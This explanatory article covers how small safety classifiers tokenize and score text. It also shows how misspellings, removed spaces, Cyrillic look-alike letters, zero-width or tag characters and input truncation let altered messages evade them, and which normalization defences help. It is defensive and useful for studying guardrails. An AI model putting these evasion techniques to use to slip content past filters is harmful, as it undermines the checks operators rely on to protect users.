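# Attacks on the tokenizers and input length limits of small safety classifiers

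## Small safety classifiers and what they see

A safety classifier is a model that scores text as harmful or harmless, so that the system around it can block the text, log it or escalate it to a person. *Purifying AI*, by Jonker and Gomstyn, compares IBM's filters for hate speech, abuse and profanity to email spam filters. Text that the classifier passes goes on to a recipient, which may be a larger language model or a human reader. A small safety classifier has from about 20 million to about 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) test their own small classifier against guard models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

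Such a model is often placed in front of a chatbot. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes a typical arrangement, in which the filter stops flagged prompts from reaching the language model and the user gets a rejection notice instead. The filter also reads the model's answer and replaces any flagged passage with a notice. The technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), on a classifier from the company Astroware, lists logging, routing and escalation as options alongside blocking.

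A website can use the same sort of model to screen comments meant for human readers. *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022) applies BERT, RoBERTa and HateBERT to this kind of text. BERT is a 2018 language model from Google that reads text but doesn't write it, and the other two are based on it.

Retrieved documents are a third place to put a filter. A chatbot that searches the web reads text that neither its operator nor its user wrote, and that text may contain instructions planted for the model to follow, an attack known as prompt injection. In *Prompt Guard 86M*, the documentation for an early classifier for this purpose, Meta rates third-party content as the riskiest input and recommends a stricter filter for it.

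### Why operators want them small

At any of these points, the filter runs on every message, and nearly all the messages are innocent. Newhauser and Zaratiana point out in *GLiGuard*, the post that announced their model, that small delays add up over a conversation when a guard checks every input and output. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, their classifier took 26 milliseconds to check a text of 64 tokens (words or parts of words that a model handles as single units), while a guard with 8 billion parameters took 426. At 1,024 tokens, their classifier took 73 milliseconds and the 8-billion-parameter guard took 486.

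Size explains only part of that difference. The large guards are decoders, the design behind chatbots, and generate their verdicts one token at a time. GLiGuard is an encoder, like BERT. It processes the whole text at once and outputs its scores directly.

Small filters save the most time for operators without GPUs. In *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity*, Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee (2024) timed a four-layer filter against one built on the twelve-layer BERT-base. The small filter was 2.4 times as fast on an A100 GPU and 6.8 times as fast on a four-core CPU, where it took 9.4 milliseconds and the larger one took 63.7.

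### Current examples

The models below are all open for download. The figures come from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, which covers both sizes of that classifier; IBM's *Granite-Guardian-HAP-125M* (2024); Fastino's *GLiGuard* and the paper on that model; and Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*. A classifier's window is the most tokens it can read in one pass.

| Classifier | Parameters | Base model | Window | What it flags |
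|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M | 22 million, without vocabulary | DeBERTa-xsmall | 512 tokens | Attempts to override a model's instructions |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M | 86 million, without vocabulary | mDeBERTa-base | 512 tokens | The same, in several languages |
| Granite Guardian HAP-125M | 125 million | 12-layer encoder | 512 tokens in IBM's sample code for related filters | Hate, abuse and profanity |
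| GLiGuard | 300 million | DeBERTa-v3-base, by way of GLiNER2 | Unclear: 512 or 2,048 tokens | 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies |
| HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B | 800 million | Qwen3.5-0.8B, a decoder | 1,200 tokens | Requests for harmful help, in 29 categories |

Meta names its 22M and 86M models after the number of parameters in the backbone, the layers that do the computing. This number excludes the table that holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. According to Microsoft's *DeBERTaV3*, the base of the 22M model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which adds 48 million parameters, and the base of the 86M model has 250,000 tokens, which add 190 million. The file that Meta distributes for the 22M model accordingly holds 70.8 million parameters. In both models, the table makes up more than two thirds of the parameters. This matters because the backbone has access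 to the text only through the table.

GLiGuard's input limit is less certain. *GLiNER2* (Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of 2,048 tokens for the general-purpose model that Fastino tuned into GLiGuard. A page from the hosting company Superlinked, *fastino/gliguard-LLMGuardrails-300M* (2026), lists 512 tokens for GLiGuard. It also lists 208 million parameters, while Fastino advertises 300 million. Fastino timed the model on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so it accepts texts of that length, but the timings don't measure how well it judges them. An operator would be wise to test its accuracy on long texts before relying on either limit.

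The definition of "harmful" also differs between models. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect only attempts to supersede instructions, whether or not the underlying request is dangerous. HaloGuard is meant to detect requests for harmful help, and Astroware states that a bare insult scores as nearly safe by design. IBM's filter is meant to catch such insults. A text that passes one of these models may therefore fall outside what the model is meant to detect, in which case it isn't evidence of evasion.

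### One message, five steps

Suppose an operator has trained a small spam classifier in much the same way as the models above, and it receives the spam message "You have won a parcel". The message goes through five steps before the classifier returns a verdict, and each step can discard information.

The system first normalizes the text, which means rewriting it in a standard form, for instance by making capitals lowercase or removing stray spaces. The message becomes "you have won a parcel". The model then doesn't have to learn "Won", "WON" and "won" separately, but lowercasing also removes capitals used for shouting and the difference between "Polish" and "polish". Some systems normalize less than others. The DeBERTaV3 models in the table, for example, keep capitals, according to Keras' *DebertaV3Backbone model*.

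Next the tokenizer, a separate program, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its row number in the vocabulary. Our message might become "you", "have", "won", "a", "par" and "cel", so the model receives six row numbers. The number for "par" doesn't record which letters it stands for, and changing a single letter in "parcel" can produce a quite different set of numbers. Tokens that are only parts of words can also strongly influence the verdict. When Tillmann and colleagues traced how their filter scored a sentence containing "shamelessly", the token "shame" contributed the most.

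The third step fits the tokens to the window. The six tokens fit easily into a window of 512, and the software fills the rest with padding. If the same sentence came at the end of a long newsletter, a system that truncates would discard it before the model scored anything. IBM's product avoids that loss by scoring text sentence by sentence, but it can miss meaning that depends on several sentences. "You have won a parcel" and "Send the delivery fee today" are each fairly harmless alone, and a model that scores them separately cannot detect the scam they suggest together. GLiGuard's input also has to include the category names, so a longer list of categories leaves less space for the message.

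Then the model scores what is left. Its layers combine information across the tokens, and a final layer typically produces one raw number for "harmful" and one for "harmless". A standard formula turns the two into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(h − s))

where h is the raw number for harmful and s the one for harmless. If the parcel message gets h = 1.2 and s = −0.4, the score is 1 / (1 + e^−1.6), or about 0.83. HaloGuard reaches its score by another route, since it is a decoder: the software compares how probable the model finds the words "safe" and "unsafe" as its next output. Either way a whole text shrinks to one number, and the reasons behind the number are gone. The number can hang on very little. In a demonstration by Tillmann and colleagues, "Those people are very bad indeed" scored 0.36, and putting "shamelessly" in place of "very" raised the score to 0.61.

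The final step compares the text's score with a threshold, the score at which the system acts. GLiGuard's default threshold is 0.5 and HaloGuard's is 0.65. The parcel message is flagged at both, but would pass if an operator had chosen 0.9. The verdict doesn't reflect how far a score is from the threshold, so texts that score 0.49 and 0.0003 both pass at a threshold of 0.5. An attacker therefore only has to get a message's score slightly below the threshold, even if the message still looks suspicious.

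### Misses, false alarms and rare harm

Two rates describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it passes as harmless. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags as harmful. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate, so either rate alone is a poor measure of performance.

Meta therefore reports how many attacks its models catch when the threshold allows a false alarm rate of 1%. On English attacks, the 86M model catches 97.5% and the 22M model 88.7%. Meta calls the small model's loss of performance minimal, which seems generous given that it misses more than four times as many attacks (11.3% against 2.5%). AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, can hide large differences in how many attacks a model catches at this threshold. The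 first version of Prompt Guard caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, but its AUC was 0.987, close to the new 86M model's 0.998.

Harm is rare in most traffic, so a classifier with a false alarm rate of only 1% can still flag more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. Of the 1,094 flagged messages, about 9% are harmful.

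Lowering the miss rate hardly helps here. A classifier that missed nothing would still flag 1,099 messages, of which only 100 were harmful. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would bring the harmful share to nearly half. This gives operators a reason to set high thresholds, which make it easier for altered text to score below them. The false alarms that a defence against evasion adds also count against it. A defence that catches every disguised message but flags an extra 1% of ordinary traffic roughly doubles the number of innocent messages that the system blocks or sends for review.

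Published results show the same effect even when toxic texts are less rare. In Superlinked's test on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, GLiGuard caught 94% of the toxic texts, but only 42% of the texts it flagged were toxic. Those figures imply that about 7% of the texts were toxic, far more than 1 in 1,000.

Both rates also depend on the test. Astroware reports a false alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% for HaloGuard across seven benchmarks. On the company's multilingual test, the false alarm rate is 22.1% for English and 68.5% for the languages of India. Some of the misses may be due to wrong labels. When Astroware's staff reviewed the errors and corrected the labels they thought clearly wrong, the miss rate fell to 3.1%. The lower figure deserves some caution because they were grading their own model, but Zaratiana and colleagues also found many disputed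 labels when they reviewed GLiGuard's errors.

### The gap between classifier and recipient

Suppose the sender of the parcel message knows about the filter. A string of random letters would probably get past it, but the recipient wouldn't understand it. The sender needs to change the message so that the classifier misclassifies it but the recipient can still understand it. Every attack described below relies on a gap between what the classifier processes and what the recipient understands, and every defence tries to close that gap.

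The five steps create the gap between what the classifier processes and what the recipient can make out. A person can still read "You have w0n a parcel" because the zero looks like an "o", but the tokenizer receives a different string. A larger model may have a longer input window than the classifier, and it can usually process more languages and writing conventions. The gap therefore depends on the recipient as much as on the classifier. A Morse code message might get past a small filter to a large model that can decode it, but most people reading it in a comment section would see only dots and dashes. An operator can narrow the gap by letting the classifier see more or by giving the recipient only the text that the classifier processed.

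Getting a message past a filter is separate from persuading its recipient. A person can read the parcel message and delete it, and a chatbot can understand a request and decline it. An attack on a chatbot may have to both evade the filter and persuade the model, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The distinction is somewhat less clear for Prompt Guard, because it looks for attempts at persuasion, but hiding an instruction from the classifier is still different from getting the model to obey it.

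A classifier can also miss a harmful request written in innocent words, even when it receives every word intact. If the spammer writes "Your delivery is waiting", the classifier may misjudge the message or have too little information to judge it. Zaratiana and colleagues found many such cases among GLiGuard's misses, including harmful requests inside long fictional stories and others in indirect phrasing. Poor judgement also causes false alarms. GLiGuard flagged "Like a gun?", a harmless fragment of conversation, apparently because of one word. Better tokenizers and longer windows would fix neither kind of error. To improve judgement, Astroware trained HaloGuard on pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

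A simple test separates most input gaps from errors of judgement. The tester writes the message out plainly, as the recipient understands it, and gives the classifier that version. If the classifier now flags the text, the original got through a gap between what the classifier saw and what the recipient understood. If it still passes the text, it misjudged the content. GLiGuard scores each prompt alone, but some prompts are harmful only in light of earlier turns. The chatbot has those turns and the classifier does not, so this counts as a gap even though nobody has altered the text.

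## How tokenizers split altered words

If the sender of the spam message leaves out a space and writes "You have won aparcel", a person will barely notice. But depending on the tokenizer, the classifier may receive fragments of other words instead of the token for "parcel".

Most current models split text with byte-pair encoding, WordPiece or Unigram. All three methods cut text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which the developers compile from a large body of text. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer assembles rarer words from several pieces. A seven-letter string such as "aparcel" has six gaps between letters, so there are 64 ways to cut it, and the three methods differ in how they choose one.

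We can compare them using a hypothetical vocabulary that contains every letter and the pieces "apar" (from words like "apart" and "apartment"), "par", "cel" and "parcel". Unlike in the earlier example, "parcel" is common enough to have its own token.

### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words into smaller units in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, and *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) describes it as one of the dominant tokenization methods for large language models.

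To build the vocabulary, a program splits every word of the training text into letters and counts the adjacent pairs. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats both steps, counting and merging, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into letters and applies the saved merges in the same order. In a toy example by Sennrich and colleagues, merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

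Here is a short invented merge list, applied to "parcel" and to "aparcel":

| Merge | "parcel" | "aparcel" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p, a, r, c, e, l | a, p, a, r, c, e, l |
| 1. a + p | no change | ap, a, r, c, e, l |
| 2. a + r | p, ar, c, e, l | ap, ar, c, e, l |
| 3. ap + ar | no change | apar, c, e, l |
| 4. p + ar | par, c, e, l | no change |
| 5. c + e | par, ce, l | apar, ce, l |
| 6. ce + l | par, cel | apar, cel |
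| 7. par + cel | parcel | no change |

When "parcel" stands alone, the tokenizer makes it a single token. In "aparcel", the first merge joins the "p" to the "a" before it. No separate "p" is left by merge 4, so the tokenizer can't form "par", which it needs to build "parcel".

Whether the tokenizer keeps the word depends on the order of the merge list. If "a + p" came after "p + ar", the tokenizer would build "par" first and end with "a" and "parcel". Byte-pair encoding can therefore keep or lose a word after the same edit, depending on which pairs were more frequent in the tokenizer's training text.

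### WordPiece

The name WordPiece goes back to Schuster and Nakajima's *Japanese and Korean voice search* (2012). Like byte-pair encoding, their method builds a vocabulary by merging, but it picks the merge that makes the training text most probable instead of the most frequent pair. BERT splits words differently, and *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) notes that "WordPiece" now refers to both procedures. BERT's version matters more here because many small classifiers are derived from BERT.

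*Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how a WordPiece tokenizer splits text. The tokenizer first separates words at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it finds the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the beginning, cuts it off, and repeats the search on the rest. Pieces that continue a word carry the prefix "##", so "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son". If some part of a word matches nothing in the vocabulary, the tokenizer replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token.

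To split "aparcel", the tokenizer checks "aparcel", "aparce" and "aparc", which are not in its vocabulary, and then "apar", which is. The remaining "cel" is also in the vocabulary (as "##cel"), so the output is "apar" and "##cel", with no token for "parcel". The tokenizer never checks "a" followed by "parcel" because it fixes the longest first piece before processing the rest.

Some typos do less damage. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), the misspelling "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s", which leaves both pieces of the correct word intact.

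Real tokenizers also lose words when a space is misplaced. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") with the space one letter too late ("güns ayısı"). The tokenizer for a multilingual version of BERT splits this into "gün", "##s", "ay" and "##ısı", so only the first word stays intact. The tokenizer for Llama 3.2, a chatbot model from Meta, produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", so neither word does.

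### Unigram

Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed a method that compares whole splits. Each token in the vocabulary has a probability, estimated from the training text. The probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(split) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

The tokenizer chooses the split with the highest product. A standard algorithm finds it without calculating all the alternatives one by one.

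Suppose that "a" has a probability of 0.05, "parcel" 0.001, "apar" 0.0001 and "cel" 0.001. The two main candidates for "aparcel" are then:

P(a) × P(parcel) = 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

P(apar) × P(cel) = 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

The split that keeps "parcel" is 500 times as probable, so Unigram picks it. Splits into many pieces are rarely the most probable, since every extra token multiplies the result by another small number. If "par" has a probability of 0.004, for instance, the split into "a", "par" and "cel" has a probability of only 0.0000002.

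Unigram builds its vocabulary in the opposite direction from byte-pair encoding. It starts with a very large set of candidate pieces and repeatedly discards those whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the training text, until the vocabulary is small enough. It always keeps single characters so that it can represent words that were not in the training text.

In Kudo's tokenizer, a token also records whether a space comes before it. In his illustration, "world" has the number 255 after a space and 12295 without one. The "parcel" in "aparcel" is thus a different token from the "parcel" in "a parcel". Keeping the letters of "parcel" together helps the classifier only if it learned in training that the two tokens mean the same thing.

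### Changed text and changed splits

Deleting a space changes the text, and the tokenizer then produces its usual split of the new text. The split can also be changed while the text stays the same, for example by giving a model "par" and "cel" when its tokenizer would keep "parcel" whole. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) defines the valid splits of a text as all the token sequences that decode to exactly that text. The tokenizer produces only one of them, called the standard or "canonical" split, and the number of others grows exponentially with the length of the text.

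Someone who posts a comment or types into a chat window can't choose among these splits, because the system tokenizes the text itself and always produces the standard split. To use another one, an attacker would need to feed token numbers directly to the model, which usually means running it on their own computer. Operators can cause the same mismatch by accident. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that a text may split differently after developers prune or replace a trained model's tokenizer.

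Research on non-standard splits still helps here because it isolates how well a model handles unfamiliar pieces when no letter has changed. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters English test questions with randomly chosen splits. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. When the researchers split everything into single characters, the figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The models appeared to process the odd splits as misspelled but readable text.

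Large models may handle broken-up words less well in other languages than in English, though. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar test in 27 languages, and Llama 3.1 lost 23.7% of its performance on average, about twice its loss in English in the study by Zheng and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks. Ghosh and Jyothi also found larger losses in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many small pieces. In some languages, an edit that hides a message from the classifier may therefore also make it useless to the large model that receives it.

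### Do small models suffer more?

Splitting an altered word plausibly causes more errors in a small classifier than in a large language model. The word "parcel" appears many times in the classifier's training data, so the classifier learns what it tends to mean. When "aparcel" is split into "apar" and "cel", which the classifier has learned from other words, it has to infer the meaning from the combination and the rest of the message. A large language model has more layers for doing this and has usually been trained on far more text, including many typos and possibly "aparcel" itself.

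Half of the argument, that broken words hurt small models badly, has good support. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that replacing a random character altered 4 to 10 times as many tokens as deleting a word at the same rate of damage, across five families of tokenizers. They then tested nine models with 23 to 335 million parameters, about the size of a small safety classifier, on judging how similar two sentences are. The models kept 87 to 89% of their usual score when a tenth of the words were deleted, but only 51 to 63% when a tenth of the characters were replaced.

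Those models turn sentences into lists of numbers for comparison, but misspellings also affect classifiers. In *Adv-BERT*, one typo per sentence lowered BERT's accuracy at recognizing positive and negative opinions from 92.9% to 86.1% when the typo was in a random word, and to 69.0% when it was in the most informative one. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports research in which misspellings reduced BERT's performance more than added or missing words did.

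The other half, that large models suffer less, is harder to establish. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated realistic typing mistakes in 12 languages and compared chat models of different sizes within three families. At a typo rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) lost 9.9% of its score, the middle one lost 5.7% and the largest (12 billion) lost 3.7%. The OLMo family followed the same pattern, but in the Qwen family the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7% and the middle one lost 8.2%.

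Other studies mostly agree with the Gemma result. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models stayed more accurate as typos accumulated. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that increasing a model's size reduces its sensitivity to typos but doesn't eliminate it, and that training on randomly varied splits also helps. Research summarized in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found that GPT-4 was the most resilient of the large models and came close to human readers.

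The main evidence against a size effect comes from Altıntaş and colleagues. They trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters in the same way with the same tokenizer, then gave them simple questions altered in many ways, from typos to unusual formatting. Accuracy fell by 26%, 26% and 22%, and they concluded that the tokenizer matters more than size. However, robustness did change with size for the alterations they call noise, such as typos and missing spaces, which are the kind this section covers.

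Tao and colleagues write that large language models degrade more gently under character noise than their small models do, but they measured the two groups differently. They recorded the loss in task scores for the small models and the shift in the predicted next word for the large ones. They found no significant link between size and how far character noise eventually shifted the predictions among 18 large models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

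Small models probably tend to lose more performance from typos than large ones, but size is an unreliable guide to any particular model. The three models that Zheng and colleagues tested were nearly the same size, yet one lost about four times as much performance as another. None of these studies tested the same altered messages on both a small safety classifier and the large model behind it, which is the comparison an operator needs. An operator can make that comparison by altering a few hundred harmless messages on an easily recognized topic and checking how often the classifier and the large model each still detect the topic.

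### Does Unigram protect a classifier?

*TokenBreak* (2025) reports that altered text could get past classifiers that use byte-pair encoding or WordPiece but not those that use Unigram, and recommends Unigram models. This may be because Unigram compares complete splits and usually chooses one that keeps a common word whole if its letters are still side by side, as in "aparcel".

Unigram loses this advantage when the edit falls inside the word. If the sender writes "parsel", none of the possible splits contains "parcel", so comparing their probabilities can't recover the word. Unigram might choose "par", "s" and "el", and WordPiece and byte-pair encoding would also have to break up the word.

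Unigram may be more vulnerable than other tokenizers to character changes. When Tao and colleagues compared tokenizers, changing a character caused the most extra disruption in SentencePiece, the software through which many models use Unigram, and the least in a form of byte-pair encoding that works on bytes. The number of disturbed tokens isn't a complete measure of harm, because a word edit shifts the model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit that disturbs the same number of tokens. Still, the comparison gives no reason to expect that Unigram's resistance to one kind of edit will carry over to others.

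*TokenBreak* lists the DeBERTa family as using Unigram tokenization, and Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built on DeBERTa-v3 models, also uses it. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) found that this tokenization can cause Prompt Guard 2 to misclassify malicious prompts.

GLiGuard is also derived from DeBERTa-v3 and presumably uses the same tokenizer. Operators of these classifiers already have whatever protection Unigram offers. Switching is difficult for anyone else, because a model's vocabulary table fits only the tokenizer it was trained with. An operator who wants Unigram generally has to pick a different base model and train a new classifier. The tokenizer is therefore worth considering when choosing between two otherwise similar models, but it is a weak reason to replace a model that works.

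### What Meta changed in Prompt Guard 2

According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the Prompt Guard 2 models use a modified tokenizer that resists "fragmented tokens or inserted whitespace". The card doesn't explain the modification.

It also does not report a test of the tokenizer. The 86M model catches far more attacks than the first Prompt Guard, which was the same size and had a base model from the same family. On AgentDojo, which tests AI agents against planted instructions, the score for preventing attacks rose from 67.6% to 81.2%. But Meta changed the training data and objective at the same time as the tokenizer, and it credits the objective for the rise in attacks caught at a false alarm rate of 1%. It is therefore unclear how much the new tokenizer contributed to these gains, if anything.

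Chester's result is more informative because it concerns Prompt Guard 2, not the older version. The tokenizer change evidently left some weaknesses in place. Meta warns in the model card that attackers may develop methods aimed specifically at bypassing the classifier. To measure what the new tokenizer adds, Meta could train the same classifier with each tokenizer and compare the miss rates on altered attacks. It would also need to compare the false alarm rates on ordinary messages with odd spacing, such as tables, computer code and text copied from PDFs.

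### Models that read characters or bytes

A more radical remedy is to stop using word pieces. A character-level model receives one token per character, and a byte-level model receives one per byte, the unit in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte, so "parsel" differs from "parcel" by only one token in either kind of model.

Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, a character-level model. They trained it the same way as BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which read word pieces, and then replaced a tenth of the characters in the test sentences. CANINE kept 70% of its score, while the other three kept between 49% and 55%. When the researchers deleted words instead, all four models kept between 85% and 90%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to changes inside words. CANINE still lost nearly a third of its score when characters were replaced. Intact tokens around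 a typo make the word easier to recognize, but the model still has to learn to do so.

The results for byte-level tokenization in *TokSuite* are more mixed. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that were identical except for their tokenizers. One used the byte-level tokenizer from the model ByT5. On English spelling and grammar errors, its accuracy fell by 4%, compared with an average of 11% for all 14 models. On English noise, its accuracy fell by 14%, only slightly less than the average of 15%.

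The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces. The model's accuracy fell by 17% on average, compared with 22% for the byte-level model. The researchers suspect that TokenMonster helps because it produces fewer different token sequences for the same word. For instance, it avoids separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, the complication that arose with "parcel" above. However, the model did worse than others on unaltered questions.

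Using bytes as tokens would greatly shrink a small classifier's embedding table. ByT5's vocabulary has only 259 entries. An embedding table with 259 rows, each as wide as in the 22M Prompt Guard model, would need about 100,000 parameters instead of the 48 million in that model's table. A developer could use the saved parameters for more layers or keep the model smaller.

The disadvantage of byte-level tokenizers is that they split text into more tokens. In the training data for *TokSuite*, 100 billion tokens covered about 471 gigabytes of text with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2, but only about 100 gigabytes with ByT5's. A byte-level classifier would therefore need nearly five times as many tokens for the same message. Part of the computation in a standard model grows with the square of the number of tokens, so checking a long message could take much more than five times as long. This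 is a serious drawback for a filter that has to run on all traffic. A 512-token window would also hold only 512 bytes, or fewer than 100 English words.

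## Misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters

A tokenizer splits the stored text, which can differ from the text on the screen. Computers store each character as a code point, a number from the Unicode standard, which covers nearly all writing systems. The "a" in "parcel" is U+0061. The Cyrillic alphabet, used for Russian, has a letter that looks the same in most fonts but is U+0430. If a spammer replaces the "a" in "parcel" with the Cyrillic letter, a person sees an ordinary word, but the tokenizer receives a string that probably never occurred in its training text.

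### Four kinds of change

There are four main ways to alter the characters of a word:

| Change | What a person sees | What the computer stores | What the tokenizer has to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "parsel" | s (U+0073) in place of c (U+0063) | A six-letter word that is probably not in its vocabulary |
| Altered spacing or punctuation | "par cel" | An extra space (U+0020) between r and c | Two short words |
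| Look-alike letter | "parcel" | Cyrillic а (U+0430) in place of a (U+0061) | A word with one foreign letter, which may become a single "unknown" token |
| Invisible character | "parcel" | A zero-width space (U+200B) between r and c | Seven characters, or six if the tokenizer deletes the invisible one first |

Any of these changes can prevent the tokenizer from producing its usual token for "parcel", but some are clearer signs of evasion than others. People misspell words and misplace spaces all the time, so a filter can't treat a typo as a sign of evasion. A Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word is much rarer, so the filter can treat it as suspicious even if it can't recognize the word.

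A person reads the last two versions of "parcel" without effort. A chatbot's tokenizer receives the altered code points, so a change that is invisible to a person may still cause the chatbot to misinterpret the word.

Number-for-letter spellings such as "w0n" fall between misspellings and look-alikes. A program can't simply replace every zero, because zeros appear in many harmless messages.

### From toxic comments to phishing mail

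Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, lowered the scores of toxic phrases to the level of harmless ones by making small changes to the text. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) cites that study and Gröndahl and colleagues (2018), *All You Need is "Love"*, as evidence that simple attacks work on toxicity models. Boucher and colleagues (2022) studied changes that a reader can't see. The figures from these older studies don't describe current classifiers.

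*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors of prompt attacks. On average, about 20% to 88% of prompt injections with altered characters got through, depending on the detector.

Invisible characters now appear in real phishing mail too. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a campaign of dubious loan offers whose senders put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". The character came from Unicode's tags block, a range of code points originally intended for marking the language of a text. The block contains an invisible copy of the basic Latin letters, and security researchers knew it as a way to hide instructions to a chatbot from human readers. The phishing senders instead wanted people to read the word and filters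 to miss it.

Microsoft's search rule for these characters matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volumes peaked at 2.37 million and stayed high until mid-May. About 96% of the matches came from senders with finance-themed domain names.

These figures count the messages that the rule matched, not the ones that reached an inbox. Microsoft states that it flagged over 99% of messages without relying on the invisible characters, using other signals such as the sender's reputation. The campaign also continued after its senders largely dropped the technique. The episode is therefore good evidence that spammers will use invisible characters on a large scale, but weak evidence that this helps them. A small classifier that receives only the text of a message is more vulnerable than Microsoft's filters because it can't use the sender's reputation.

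### One disguised word, step by step

Normalization can undo many of these changes before the tokenizer splits the word. Suppose a message contains "parcel" with four alterations: a full-width "p" (a wide version for use alongside Chinese and Japanese characters), a Cyrillic "а", a zero-width space and an "s" in place of the "c". A thorough system might clean it up as follows:

| Step | Characters after the step |
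|---|---|
| As received | full-width p, Cyrillic а, r, zero-width space, s, e, l |
| 1. Unicode normalization (NFKC) | p, Cyrillic а, r, zero-width space, s, e, l |
| 2. Removal of invisible characters | p, Cyrillic а, r, s, e, l |
| 3. Replacement of look-alikes | p, a, r, s, e, l |
| 4. Spelling correction | p, a, r, c, e, l |

Each step repairs only one alteration. If an operator documents only that the system "normalizes Unicode", it may be running just the first step, which would leave three of the four alterations in this word.

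### Unicode's normalization forms

Unicode often has several ways to store essentially the same text. For example, "é" can be one code point, or an "e" followed by a separate accent called a combining mark. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms that remove such differences, and distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters, like the two versions of "é", should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalents are the same underlying character in different styles, such as a full-width and an ordinary "p", or a superscript and a normal 5.

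NFKC, the form that matters most here, covers both kinds of equivalence. The program first breaks every character into parts until none can be broken down further. It then puts combining marks into a fixed order. Finally, it merges letters and marks back into single characters wherever a canonical equivalent exists.

*Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating transcription software, gives an example of NFKC normalization. The input is the long s of old printed books (U+017F) followed by a combining dot below. NFKC replaces the long s with an ordinary "s", then merges the "s" and the dot into the single character "ṣ" (U+1E63). NFC doesn't replace compatibility equivalents, so it would leave the long s unchanged.

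In our disguised word, NFKC replaces the full-width "p". It leaves the Cyrillic "а" because Unicode classes it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. The zero-width space also stays because it has no simpler equivalent.

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it removes differences of style that sometimes carry meaning. For example, 2⁵ becomes 25, and 1¼ becomes 11/4. Such errors will seldom change a safety classifier's verdict, but they matter if the recipient gets the rewritten text. Most computer code is safe because NFKC never changes plain unaccented English letters, digits or punctuation.

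### The table of confusable characters

For look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, provides a table that assigns each character a prototype, meaning the character or characters it resembles. The prototype of Cyrillic "а" is Latin "a". A program uses the table to compute a "skeleton" for a string:

1. It breaks accented characters into letters and marks.
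2. It deletes the characters that normally don't display.
3. It replaces every remaining character with its prototype.
4. It repeats the first step, in case the prototypes contain accented characters.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. If the text mixes writing directions, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. A website can compare skeletons to check whether a new user name imitates an existing one.

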